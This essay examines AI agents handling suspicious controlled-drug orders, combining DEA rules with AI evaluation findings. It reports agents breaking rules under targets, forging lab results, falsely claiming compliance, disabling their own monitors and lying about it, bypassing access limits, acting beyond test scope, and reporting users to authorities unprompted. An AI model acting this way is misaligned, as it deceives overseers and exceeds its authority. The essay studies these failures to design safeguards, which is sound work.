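*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but the database contained only 30. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 other patients so they would qualify, and labeled the changes corrections of data errors. Rochester's staff did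 something similar when they wrote that dispensing data supported an order.

Claude Opus 4.7 never broke the rules in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 broke them in 21% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Nine of the 12 models broke them in at least a quarter of their runs. Some of these models now have successors, which may not be safer. When Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors, the two clearest changes in the violation rate were increases, from 6% to 21% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40% to 63% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

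Each scenario had two versions. One demanded the result outright, and the other only described the target and what depended on it. Across all models, the violation rate in the paired results was about 34% for the demand and 29% for the softer version, so an operator can't rely on gentle wording to remove the pressure. The experiment had no version without a target, so it can't show how many violations the target caused. Other AI models judged the runs, and no human checked their scores.

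Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, compared agents with and without extra pressure. They built 97 scenarios in seven simulated organisations, and in each scenario the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. To add pressure, they told the agent to see the task through and sent up to six automatic reminders when it stopped early. This pressure resembles a delivery target, where the job isn't done until the order ships, rather than a sales quota.

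Across 12 open models, the pressure raised the violation rate from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document. When the user stated the same rule in the instructions, the rate was 4.7% without pressure and 8.5% with it. Under pressure, the rate for document rules ranged from 1% for GLM 5.3 to nearly 90% for gpt-oss-120b. In 98% of these violations, the rule had already appeared on screen, so the agents had rarely missed it. An operator should therefore put the duty to flag in the agent's main instructions, although the agent may still violate it.

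The agents' reports were unreliable too. In a sample of 178 violations under pressure, 60 of the final reports falsely claimed compliance, and only 67 disclosed the violation. In one case, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval the finance chief never gave, then submitted a regulatory return without his signature. The sample included only tasks on which the agent had complied when not under pressure, so these proportions may not hold for violations in general.

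Lee and colleagues' results may overstate the problem for a well-designed order desk, because their agents could not ask anyone with authority for help. The researchers also tested no proprietary models. Neither experiment was designed for an agent that sells to customers and must also report them. Based on both experiments, many models would probably face a similar conflict, but the rates vary so much that an operator needs to test the model it plans to use.

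### Agents that switched off their monitoring

An AI agent may also weaken a safeguard during routine work, even without a sales target. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two such cases from internal coding jobs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve their monitoring but took routine instructions as permission to weaken it.

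On 3 October an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system disabled automatic alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history. In a second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent moving a program removed its monitor to match a reference version, then told the user it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

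OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many jobs its agents completed normally. The cases still show how an order-handling agent could go wrong. If its operator told it to stop emailing a customer, it might also stop the alerts about that customer's orders. If it had to make one warehouse's settings match another's, it might delete a check that only the first warehouse had.

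### Should one agent both sell and flag?

The argument for using separate agents has four premises:

1. An agent under pressure to complete orders will sometimes ignore a reason to flag one.
2. An agent that only judges orders will be under less of this pressure.
3. The selling agent can't overrule, disable or mislead the agent that judges orders.
4. The mistakes this prevents matter more than the extra cost and delay.

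If all four are true, the operator should separate the two jobs.

There is good evidence that sales pressure affects the selling agent for many models, but not for all. Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs, which weakens the case for separating selling from flagging. But Li and colleagues calculate that, at the 95% confidence level, it could still fail in up to 8.8% of such scenarios. Even a much lower rate would matter to a distributor with millions of orders.

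It is less certain how far separation would relieve the pressure. In Unfinished-Bench, removing the instructions to keep going cut violations of document rules by only about a quarter. But those agents still had a task that they could complete only by breaking a rule. An agent whose task is to judge an order can finish by flagging it or by clearing it. The operator would lose this advantage by scoring the agent on how many orders it releases, which would bias it toward clearing them. Scoring it on how many it flags would create the opposite bias. Scoring its accuracy on test orders and on thoroughly investigated real orders would be better.

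A cheaper option is to keep one agent and count a justified flag as a completed order. This is worth trying where mistakes would do little harm. But if the agent also has a revenue target, flagging an order still loses a sale that would have counted toward it.

The third premise depends on how the operator builds the system. Rochester had a separate compliance department with its own software, but Doud controlled its budget and the compliance chief released orders on his instructions. A separate flagging agent would be no more independent if the selling agent could edit its flags. The shipping software should release an order only after the flagging agent has cleared it or an authorised person has approved it. Neither the selling agent nor sales managers should be able to change limits, flags, logs or the flagging agent's instructions. Otherwise, a sales manager could do by editing one instruction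 what Doud needed years of emails to do.

The flagging agent should also read the original records rather than the selling agent's summary, which may be false. It will sometimes need information that only the selling agent has, such as a customer's remark that a hospice has opened nearby. The settlement requires sales staff to pass on compliance information promptly, and the selling agent can do the same by forwarding the whole conversation.

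Separation should add little cost when the check is automatic, so it seems worthwhile for controlled drugs and other goods that could cause serious harm. A stationery wholesaler might reasonably decide it doesn't need a second agent.

### When both agents are copies of one model

Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes, but how much this matters depends on why the selling agent lets a bad order through. A copy without a sales target may well stop an order that the selling agent recognised as bad but shipped to meet its target. However, a forged dispensing report that fools the selling agent will probably fool the copy too.

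Li and colleagues provide some evidence on the first kind of mistake. They later asked each model to judge its own runs, and depending on the model, it recognised between 61% and 96% of its violations as unethical. Together, the 11 models that broke rules recognised 247 of 298 violations, or about 83%. So in most cases a model could recognise the wrong once it no longer had to meet the target. This is encouraging for separation, but the judge had a full record of what the agent had done. A customer's forged document is harder to recognise because the customer doesn't supply a record of the forgery. The 83% also doesn't measure how often a judge would condemn honest work.

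Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a selling agent would let through 100 bad orders, 60 because of its sales target and 40 because forged records fooled it. A second copy of the agent that catches 83% of the first group and none of the second would stop about 50. A different model that did equally well on the first group and caught half of the forgeries would stop about 70. A second copy can therefore be useful and still miss many bad orders.

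Different models may share weaknesses too, so the operator should measure the overlap by giving both agents the same test orders. If each agent misses 10% of the suspicious ones and their errors are independent, about 1% will get past both. If 8% get past both, the second agent is catching few of the orders the first one misses.

When the overlap is large, checking the customer's story with an independent source may help more than using a different model. A fixed limit in ordinary software also helps, because a persuasive letter can't change it.

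## When to hold, escalate, refuse or ship an order

An agent with no sales target still has to decide whether to ship, hold, refuse or escalate a doubtful order. These actions differ in their downsides and in whether the company can undo them.

| Action | What happens | Main cost | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The order waits while someone investigates | Delay, during which a patient may run out of medicine | Yes, except for the lost time |
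| Escalate | A person with authority takes over the decision | That person's time, and usually more delay | Yes |
| Refuse | The company cancels the order | A lost sale and perhaps an untreated patient, if the order was legitimate | Partly, because the customer can order again |
| Ship | The goods leave the warehouse | Harm from diversion, if the order was not legitimate | Rarely, once the pharmacy has the drugs |

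Holding an order is the natural first step because the company can still escalate, refuse or ship it later. But a hold that lasts too long is in effect a refusal, since a pharmacist who needs tablets for tomorrow's patients gains little if the distributor releases them in two weeks. Reporting the order is a separate decision, and a company can do it alongside any of these four actions.

### Four rules for suspicious orders

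Before 2007, distributors often shipped suspicious orders and reported them later. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2020), the DEA described how some companies sent "excessive purchase" reports at the end of the month, after filling the orders. Others reported an order and shipped it anyway, sometimes after checking only that the customer had a DEA registration. Shipping first spares patients any delay, and a late report can still help investigators. But if a pharmacy orders on 2 March and the distributor reports it on 31 March, the pharmacy has had four weeks to sell the pills.

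The DEA rejected this approach in its case against Southwood Pharmaceuticals. DEA investigators alleged that Southwood sold large quantities of controlled drugs to internet pharmacies (*Internet Pharmaceutical Supplier Shut Down*, 2006). The agency suspended the company's registration in November 2006 and revoked it in July 2007 (*Southwood Pharmaceuticals, Inc.; Revocation of Registration*, 2007).

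Southwood at first checked only its customers' licences and registrations. DEA officials then told the company that its internet customers were probably breaking the law, but it kept selling to all of them while it investigated. The DEA concluded that the foreseeable result was the likely diversion of millions of doses of hydrocodone. An immediate hold would have prevented those sales, however long the investigation took.

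Under the rule from Southwood, as Pillard restated it in the Masters case, a distributor must report a suspicious order (the Reporting Requirement) and then either refuse it or clear it by investigation (the Shipping Requirement). Rannazzisi wrote in his December 2007 letter that reporting an order does not excuse a distributor that knew, or should have known, that its customer was diverting the drugs.

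The D.C. Circuit did not rule on whether the DEA could impose the Shipping Requirement. It didn't need to, because the DEA had revoked Masters' registration for failing to report suspicious orders. Masters argued that the agency had invented the requirement without the public comment process that new regulations normally need. It pointed out that the written security rules required distributors only to check a customer's registration in good faith and report suspicious orders. A distributor would still be unwise to ignore the requirement, since the DEA treats it as binding.

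In November 2020 the DEA proposed adding a similar choice to its regulations. The rule would apply to any order that a company received "under suspicious circumstances", including orders that software had flagged or held. The company could report the order immediately and refuse it, or it could investigate. If it dispelled every suspicious circumstance within seven calendar days of receiving the order, it could ship without reporting. Otherwise it would have to report the order and refuse it.

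The proposal does not appear to be in force. DEA's list of new documents from July to 4 December 2026 includes a 60-day notice on suspicious orders, dated 29 July, but no final rule on them. The regulation quoted earlier contains neither the two options nor the seven-day limit.

The industry's response to the proposal was mixed. HDA (2021), the distributors' trade association, generally agreed with the two options. NCPA (2021), which represents community pharmacists, asked for ten business days, normally two weeks, instead of seven calendar days. The extra time would help a reviewer verify a pharmacy's explanation but could leave a legitimate pharmacy waiting twice as long. *The Drug Enforcement Administration’s Proposed “Two-Option” Format for Suspicious Order Reporting*, by the law firm Frier Levitt, calls the proposal a lost opportunity and inconsistent with the DEA's earlier guidance.

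The criticism about consistency is partly right. Rannazzisi's letters told distributors to report all suspicious orders and to investigate them before shipping. But the DEA's Masters decision had already accepted that a company need not report a flagged order if its investigation showed that the order was not suspicious.

The difference could greatly affect how much the DEA learns. The Federal Register notice gives an average of 338,840 suspicious order reports a year between 2014 and 2018. The DEA assumed that companies would refuse 10% of suspicious orders immediately, clear 80% after investigation and refuse the remaining 10%. On those assumptions, annual reports would fall to about 67,800. But elsewhere in the notice, the DEA predicted that the number of reported orders would stay at current levels.

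The DEA based the 80% figure on its general understanding of the business and informal conversations with companies. It also believed that companies were already reporting every flagged order, whether or not they had cleared it. That belief is hard to reconcile with Rochester's record of reporting four of about 8,300 held orders during part of the same period. The number of flagged orders was probably much higher than the number of reports.

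The 2022 settlement is stricter and generally requires the three largest distributors to block and report an order that exceeds a threshold, even if an investigation might have cleared it.

| Rule | When a suspicious order may ship | When the DEA receives a report | Result if nobody investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship first, report later | Immediately | After shipment, sometimes at the end of the month | The drugs have already gone |
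| Southwood and Masters | After an investigation shows that diversion is unlikely | When the distributor discovers the suspicious order | The distributor must refuse the order |
| 2020 proposal | After the distributor dispels every suspicious circumstance | Within seven days, unless the distributor clears the order | The distributor must report and refuse the order |
| 2022 settlement | Generally not, if it exceeds the threshold | After the order exceeds the threshold | The distributor blocks and reports the order |

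Reporting orders before investigating them helps the DEA see patterns across distributors, an advantage the 2020 proposal would give up. Suppose five distributors receive large orders from the same pharmacy and each accepts the same false explanation. If they report first, the DEA can see that the pharmacy has approached all five, but if they investigate first and clear the orders, it receives no suspicious order reports from them. The proposal's deadline and detailed records are still useful, and an operator could adopt both while keeping a central list of every flagged order, including those it later cleared.

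### Why trimming an order destroys the signal

A distributor may try to avoid the choice by cutting an order to a permitted size. Suppose two pharmacies each have a limit of 10,000 tablets. One orders 10,000 and the other orders 30,000, but an employee changes the second order to 10,000 before shipping it. The sales records for the two pharmacies are now identical, so nobody who reads them later can tell which pharmacy tried to buy three times its limit.

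The pharmacy can do the same with five distributors. If each trims its order to 10,000, the pharmacy receives 50,000 tablets while every company's records show an ordinary customer. The DEA may eventually notice the total in ARCOS, its database of shipments, but companies have until 15 days after each quarter ends to report them. ARCOS also wouldn't show that the pharmacy had asked for 150,000.

Trimming is also a poor way to prevent diversion. If the pharmacy intends to sell the tablets illegally, it can sell the 10,000 it receives. A distributor may have a good reason to ship part of an order, but it should preserve and report the original request and treat the smaller quantity as a new order that needs its own justification.

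### A decision rule

How suspicious an order must be before a company acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the order will be diverted. Acting against a legitimate order causes harm C(wrong action), and failing to act against a diverted one causes harm C(missed diversion).

Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(wrong action), and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C(missed diversion). Acting is therefore cheaper when

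*p* > C(wrong action) / (C(wrong action) + C(missed diversion)).

Suppose that wrongly reporting an order does 1 unit of harm and failing to report a diverted order does 50. The company should then report when the probability of diversion exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If wrongly refusing an order does 20 units of harm and shipping a diverted order does 80, it should refuse when the probability exceeds 20/100, or 20%. The numbers are invented, but it makes sense to assign more harm to shipping a diverted order than to failing to report one, because a refusal stops the shipment, while a report only gives the DEA a chance to act.

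An agent that gives each order a single suspicion score therefore needs different thresholds for reporting and refusing. An order with a 10% chance of diversion is well above the threshold for a report and well below the threshold for a refusal. If the agent uses 20% for both, it will fail to report this order, and if it uses 2% for both, it will refuse orders that are up to 98% likely to be legitimate.

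To know when to hold an order and investigate, the company has to look beyond the two bars and ask what an investigation might change. In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flagged orders were diverted, so the chance of diversion is about 15%. With the invented costs, the average cost per order is 12.3 if the company ships them all and 16.9 if it refuses them all, so without more information it should ship them.

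But suppose the agent verifies each customer's story and, as before, 90% of legitimate customers and 10% of dishonest ones pass. If it ships the orders that pass and refuses the rest, it ships nine diverted orders and refuses 49.5 legitimate ones on average. The average cost falls to about 2.9 per order. That is 9.4 less than the cost of shipping everything, so holding and investigating orders is worthwhile if it costs less than 9.4 per order.

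The orders that pass still have a 2.0% chance of diversion, almost exactly the threshold for reporting. Small changes in the invented costs would put them above or below it, so an operator shouldn't treat the threshold as precise. The formula also doesn't replace the DEA's rule that an investigation must dispel every red flag.

### Where the numbers are weakest

The harm from missed diversion is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how many diverted tablets lead to an addiction or overdose and how many buyers would otherwise have found another supply. Suppose wrongly refusing an order does 20 units of harm. If missed diversion also does 20, the agent should refuse when the probability of diversion is above 50%, but if missed diversion does 400, that threshold falls below 5%. Both harms grow with the size of the order, though probably not at the same rate.

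Official estimates are little help in deciding what to do with an order. In the Federal Register notice, the DEA valued the time its proposal would save compliance staff at $52.46 an hour, but admitted it had no strong basis for estimating how often companies investigate orders or how much time its database would save them. It gave no dollar value for preventing diversion or for delaying a patient's medicine.

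The result also depends on whose losses the operator counts. If a distributor counts only its own money, refusing a good order may cost it 20 in lost business and shipping a bad one may cost it 5 in expected penalties, so it would refuse only when diversion was at least 80% likely. An operator should therefore include harm to patients and the public, and someone outside the sales department should set the figures.

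Finally, the score has to be a probability of diversion. If software gives an order a score of 20 out of 100, the operator can't assume a 20% chance of diversion. To estimate the chance, the operator has to investigate a sample of orders with that score and count how many look diverted. Some diverted orders will pass even a thorough investigation, so the estimate will probably be too low.

### One order from start to finish

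In the earlier example, a pharmacy that normally buys 5,000 oxycodone tablets a month orders 15,000, which exceeds its limit of 10,000. The ordering software puts the oxycodone on hold, records the full quantity ordered and releases the rest of the delivery. The agent can investigate the hold but can't remove it by editing the order.

The agent opens the pharmacy's file, reads the latest dispensing data and lists any other red flags. An authorised employee also checks a DEA tool, introduced in 2019, that shows how many distributors sold a drug to a customer in the latest six months of available data and how much each one sold, without naming them. For this pharmacy, it shows one other supplier, which sold it about 5,000 tablets a month. Because companies report this data quarterly, it can be over three months old, so it does not show whether the pharmacy has recently lost that supplier.

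The agent then asks the pharmacist for an explanation, and he replies that a hospice has opened nearby. The agent gets the hospice's phone number from a public register rather than from the pharmacist, and asks a staff member to call. The hospice confirms that it buys from the pharmacy and has 20 patients who take an average of six oxycodone tablets a day.

Those patients need about 3,600 tablets a month, but the pharmacy ordered 10,000 more than usual. Although the pharmacist's story is true, it doesn't explain the other 6,400 tablets. If the hospice had 55 such patients, they would need 9,900 tablets, which would explain almost the whole increase. Masters' employees never made this calculation for City View's nursing homes.

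The agent sends the case to a named compliance reviewer who does not work in sales, with a summary that gives the original quantity, the confirmed need and the unexplained amount, and links to the evidence. The summary also meets the record-keeping standard in the DEA's 2020 proposal. Under that standard, a company would have to do more than tick a box marked "customer contacted" and would write down what made the order suspicious, what it did to investigate, what it learned and the specific reason it dismissed each concern.

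If the reviewer doesn't respond within two working hours, the software passes the case to a deputy and then to the head of compliance. The order stays on hold throughout. On the seventh day, the software cancels it and marks the DEA report as overdue until someone deals with it. The two-hour limit is an example, but the company must have enough people on duty to meet whatever limit it chooses.

Only a compliance employee can release this order, using a login the agent doesn't have. The agent could release an order itself if checks accounted for every red flag and the operator had approved that kind of release in advance. Here, the reviewer asks about the other 6,400 tablets and gets no satisfactory answer, so the reviewer refuses the order and reports it. The pharmacy may submit a new order for the hospice's patients, but the company must investigate that order separately.

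### Silence, urgent need and pressure

Some approval systems ship an order unless someone objects by a deadline. This is a bad rule for suspicious orders because it releases the most orders when reviewers are busiest. With the workload alleged at AmerisourceBergen, most flagged orders would ship without a decision.

Treating silence as refusal also harms some people, but they will usually complain, so the company can correct the mistake. Silence from pharmacists and the DEA should be treated the same way. A red flag remains if the pharmacist never answers a question, and the DEA's failure to respond to a report doesn't give the distributor permission to ship.

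Urgent medical need can justify a faster decision, but a dishonest customer can also claim that patients are waiting. When a customer says an order is urgent, the agent should send it straight to someone on call, who can confirm the need with the hospice or the prescribing doctor. In the worked example, the hospice's patients need 120 tablets a day, so a three-day supply is only 360 tablets.

The formula gives that small supply a different threshold for refusal. Suppose diverting the full order would do 80 units of harm. If harm is proportional to quantity, diverting 360 of its 15,000 tablets would do about 1.9 units. If leaving the patients without pain relief would do 100 units, refusing the small supply makes sense only when the chance of diversion is above about 98%. The company would still need to confirm the patients' need, record the supply as a separate order and keep the larger order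 on hold. It should also count emergency supplies, because a pharmacy that receives one every three days is getting around the hold.

Customers may also threaten to leave, complain to a manager or send the same request repeatedly, but none of this is evidence about diversion. The agent should reopen a case when it receives information it can verify that may be evidence, such as a new dispensing report, and otherwise repeat that the order is under review.

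Repeated requests are more dangerous when the agent can release the order. If each message had a 1% chance of wrongly persuading it to do so, and the chances were independent, at least one of 50 messages would succeed about 39% of the time. Removing the agent's power to release unresolved orders is safer than relying on it to refuse every request.

### Do agents stop when they should?

Recent incidents suggest that capable agents don't always stop when they meet a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

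Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations after Claude bypassed site limits, although the company found minimal real-world impact, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The report describes selected cases and doesn't give a failure rate for normal work, but an agent handling orders might find similar workarounds. If it can't ship 15,000 tablets, it might ship three orders of 5,000 or use another branch's account. The shipping software therefore needs to enforce the hold on every route to the customer.

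Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%.

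That rate can't be applied to ordering. The institute gave the model a hacking task, deliberately left internet access on and ran it without the cyber safeguards used for models on general release. An order-handling agent would have a more ordinary task and more safeguards. But the test shows that an agent can go beyond its assignment when no external control stops it.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards can take too long. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. The fourth happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August.

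Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million, or about 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This suggests such incidents were rare, but a search months later can't bring back a shipment, so orders have to be checked before they ship, as was true for drugs before 2007.

Anthropic now uses this kind of control in its own testing. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An order desk could use the same sequence, but someone must still decide what happens to the customer's order after the task ends.

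Unfinished-Bench didn't test whether an agent will ask that person for help, because its agents had no escalation route. An operator can test this by giving its agent pairs of orders that differ in one fact. For example, the hospice might confirm that it has 55 patients in one version and not answer the phone in the other.

The operator should measure both how often the agent escalates unresolved orders and how often it escalates orders it could have cleared. An agent that escalated everything would score perfectly on the first measure but leave reviewers with as much work as they had before. In some tests, the agent's request should go unanswered past the deadline while the customer keeps asking for the goods and the agent has another way to ship them.

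## When to report outside the company, and whether an AI agent may do so

Refusing a suspicious order stops one sale, but the pharmacy can place the same order with another distributor. Reports let the DEA connect the two attempts. Suppose that 2% of pharmacies divert drugs, and that a distributor is four times as likely to report one of them as to report an honest pharmacy. One report raises the chance that a pharmacy is diverting drugs from 2% to about 7.5%, so a single report is weak evidence. If three distributors report the pharmacy independently, the chance rises to about 57%.

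The calculation would be wrong if the distributors used the same AI model and it made the same mistakes for each of them. It also assumes that someone at the DEA compares the three reports.

### What the DEA did with the reports

For years the DEA was unable to do this. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) covers the agency's work on opioids from fiscal 2010 to 2017. The DEA had built a database for suspicious order reports in 2008. About 1,400 manufacturers and distributors had to report, but the database held reports from only eight, which had agreed to send them to headquarters. Most reports went to field offices, and nobody uploaded them. When the inspectors asked for those reports, the DEA couldn't find them.

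Eight companies are about 0.6% of the total, though they may have sold a much larger share of the drugs. The DEA's later average for 2014 to 2018 is also somewhat doubtful, because it may leave out many of the lost reports.

ARCOS, the shipments database, was a poor substitute for distributors' reports. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the DEA often had to wait a year before ARCOS contained all the data needed for a full analysis. ARCOS also did not track benzodiazepines, the sedatives that include alprazolam. A distributor's report could have reached the DEA within days and covered those drugs too.

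The DEA's failure to keep track of reports is a weak defence for a distributor that didn't file them. A field office could still act on a single report, and a distributor that treated an order as suspicious also had to refuse it or investigate. But the DEA's failure does make it harder to claim that more reports alone would have prevented many deaths.

The Justice Department's Inspector General recommended that all suspicious order reports go to DEA headquarters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department slams DEA for allowing dramatic oxycodone production increase* (2019). Congress had already ordered a central database in 2018, and the DEA opened an online version in October 2019. Central reporting should stop field offices from losing reports, but investigators still have to act on the reports. The Inspector General found that from 2013 the DEA rarely used its strongest tool,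 an order that immediately suspends a company's registration.

Federal agencies use notices like the DEA's July 2026 notice on suspicious orders to ask for comments on the paperwork they require, including whether the information is useful in practice. For suspicious order reports, the best answer would be a count of the investigations that began with a report or relied on one.

### Pooling the sales data

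The 2022 settlement adds a clearinghouse that collects the distributors' sales records, so that a pattern can emerge even if no company reports it. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel, which represents the three large distributors and the states, describes the plan in its *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022). In the first phase, due to start in November 2023, the distributors would submit their sales of controlled and other drugs daily or almost daily, and name the pharmacies they had dropped or turned away over controlled drugs.

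Each distributor could then see a pharmacy's total orders from all participating companies, but not who had sold what. In the earlier example, five distributors each cut a pharmacy's order to 10,000 tablets. If all five took part in the clearinghouse, each would learn that the pharmacy was getting far more than 10,000.

The plan covered only the three largest companies at first and left smaller distributors, such as Rochester, to a second phase tentatively set for February 2025, even though a pharmacy dropped by a large distributor will probably turn to a small one. It also gave the states direct access to the data, while the DEA would only "potentially" receive customised reports.

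In a later phase, the clearinghouse might have set thresholds for all three distributors, checked orders before they shipped, and told the companies which ones to hold or block. An invitation to bidders set November 2025 as the target date for this phase. A central system would have far more data than any one distributor, but a single badly set threshold would affect all three.

The plan requires a distributor's system to send a "zero report" on days with no sales, so that a broken connection isn't mistaken for a day without sales. An order-handling agent should likewise report when it finds no suspicious orders, because an agent that has stopped checking also produces no flags.

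### Too many reports

A distributor that fails to report a suspicious order may lose its registration, while an unnecessary report does it almost no harm. If it considers only its own interests, it will report on very slight evidence. Some of the reports Rochester filed after prosecutors began demanding documents may have been defensive.

Banks have a similar duty to report suspicious transactions. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that represents large US banks and wants lighter rules, published a survey of 19 banks. They had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, because investigators can search the government's database without contacting the bank. But a bank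 that hears nothing about most of its reports has little chance to learn which ones were worth filing.

Defensive reports can hide the useful ones. Suppose 1,000 pharmacies all buy from the same three distributors, and 20 of the pharmacies divert drugs.

| | Selective reporting | Defensive reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a distributor reports a diverting pharmacy | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that it reports an honest pharmacy | 10% | 60% |
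| Pharmacies with at least two reports | 34 | 654 |
| Diverting pharmacies among them | 7 | 19 |

In this invented example, if the DEA has time to investigate 34 pharmacies, selective reporting leads it to seven that divert drugs. Under defensive reporting, it could start with the 226 pharmacies that all three distributors reported, but 34 picked at random from those would include only about two that divert drugs. Defensive reporting is better only if the DEA can investigate hundreds of pharmacies. The right amount of reporting therefore depends partly on how many reports the recipient can investigate.

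AI agents could make this worse, because they can write a long, polished report about every flag. The legal standard for suspicion is low, so an operator can't solve the problem by withholding reports, but it can make them easier to rank. Each report should begin with the specific fact that raised the suspicion, list the checks the company made, and state how much remains unexplained. The statute covers a suspicious order "or series of orders", so an agent could also group a pharmacy's related orders in one report.

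### Filing reports and drafting them

An agent can take part in reporting in several ways, which differ mainly in who decides.

| What the agent does | Who decides to report | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Files a report that the law requires and its operator has authorised | The operator, in advance | The same error in many reports |
| Drafts a report for a person to file | The person | The person drops the report or approves it unread |
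| Contacts an authority on its own judgement | The agent | A false or manipulated accusation |

Letting an AI agent file reports that its operator has authorised needs little new justification. In 2022 AmerisourceBergen already planned to automatically report order lines that exceeded a limit, which needed only ordinary software. An AI agent would add a written explanation. The operator should choose in advance the recipient, the form and the kinds of order to report. Software should copy the drug, quantity and date from the original order so that the agent can't get them wrong, and the report should link to the evidence so that a reader can check the agent's explanation.

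If the agent only drafts reports, a person can review them before they reach the DEA, but that person may find it hard to spot a bad draft. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent that investigated 60 possible fraud cases after a simpler statistical classifier had scored them. The agent got 39 right and the classifier 43, a gap too small to show that the agent was worse in general. But the agent often wrote a coherent explanation even when it changed a correct decision to a wrong one, so coherence was not a reliable sign of good judgement.

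The same study tested a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent contradicted a confident classifier. The rule caught only two of the agent's 21 errors, though it sent no correct decisions for review. The researchers chose the rule after seeing the errors, so it may do worse on new cases.

A draft may also leave out the most important point. *ScamWorld* (2026) put web-browsing agents on simulated fraudulent websites. The researchers examined 220 runs in which the agent raised a specific concern near the end but was still deceived. In 164 of them (about 75%), the concern appeared in the agent's reasoning but in none of its responses. An operator should require the agent to list every concern in a separate field, and auditors should compare that list with the agent's reasoning.

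A reviewer who can quietly discard a draft report could repeat the failure at Masters, whose staff released hundreds of held orders without reporting them. The reviewer should be able to correct a draft but have to record a reason for rejecting it. If nobody acts before the deadline, the software should file the report, since the operator can authorise this in advance.

### The argument for letting the agent decide

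These safeguards depend on the operator wanting to report suspicious orders. At Masters and Rochester, an agent that could only escalate internally would have sent its concerns to the people who were suppressing the reports. An employee who had lost faith in the company could at least have called the DEA.

If agents replace those employees, fewer people will know what the company is doing, so fewer could refuse to take part or report it. Agents may also be more willing to go along with it. In *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, Purcell, Köbis and colleagues cite earlier experiments suggesting that people ask AI agents for profitable misconduct more often than they ask humans, and that the agents comply more often. They therefore tested outside observers as a check.

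*AIs as Whistleblowers* adds that AI systems inside a company can read its files and messages, so they may see evidence that no single employee sees. The essay accepts that developers consider reporting by AI systems undesirable today, but argues that they have never trained models to do it well, for example by matching the strength of a report to the evidence. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) also argues that artificial agents should be able to blow the whistle, as long as institutions verify their reports and guard against false reports and deliberate manipulation.

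### The argument against

Institutions of that kind do not yet exist for drug orders, and without them the objections are strong. An agent might find 200 unreported orders in the records it can see and conclude that the company is hiding them, even though the company's lawyers are already discussing them with the DEA. An employee who found the same orders could check informally with a colleague before accusing anyone.

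Outsiders can also plant evidence. A competitor could email the order desk a forged memo in which managers agree to conceal diversion. If the memo leads one agent to contact the DEA, the competitor can send similar memos to every company that uses the same model.

Even fairly accurate agents would make many false accusations, because serious cover-ups are rare. Suppose 100,000 companies use such agents and 100 of them are hiding crimes. If the agents report 80% of the guilty companies and wrongly report 0.5% of the others, the authorities will receive 80 correct accusations and about 500 false ones. The authorities might reasonably start to ignore reports from AI.

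A human whistleblower can testify, answer questions about what they saw, and be punished for lying, and the law gives many of them some protection against retaliation. None of this applies to an AI agent. Someone it falsely accuses can't hold it to account, and its operator can switch it off for making a true accusation.

Human employees also make mistakes and hold grudges, so these objections do not rule out an agent ever being a good whistleblower. But they mean it would need better evidence, a recipient that expects its reports, and some way for the accused to respond.

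### How often agents report without permission

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which describes the model's testing, reported that the model frequently took drastic action when it saw egregious wrongdoing, had access to a command line and had instructions such as "act boldly". It locked users out of systems and sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement.

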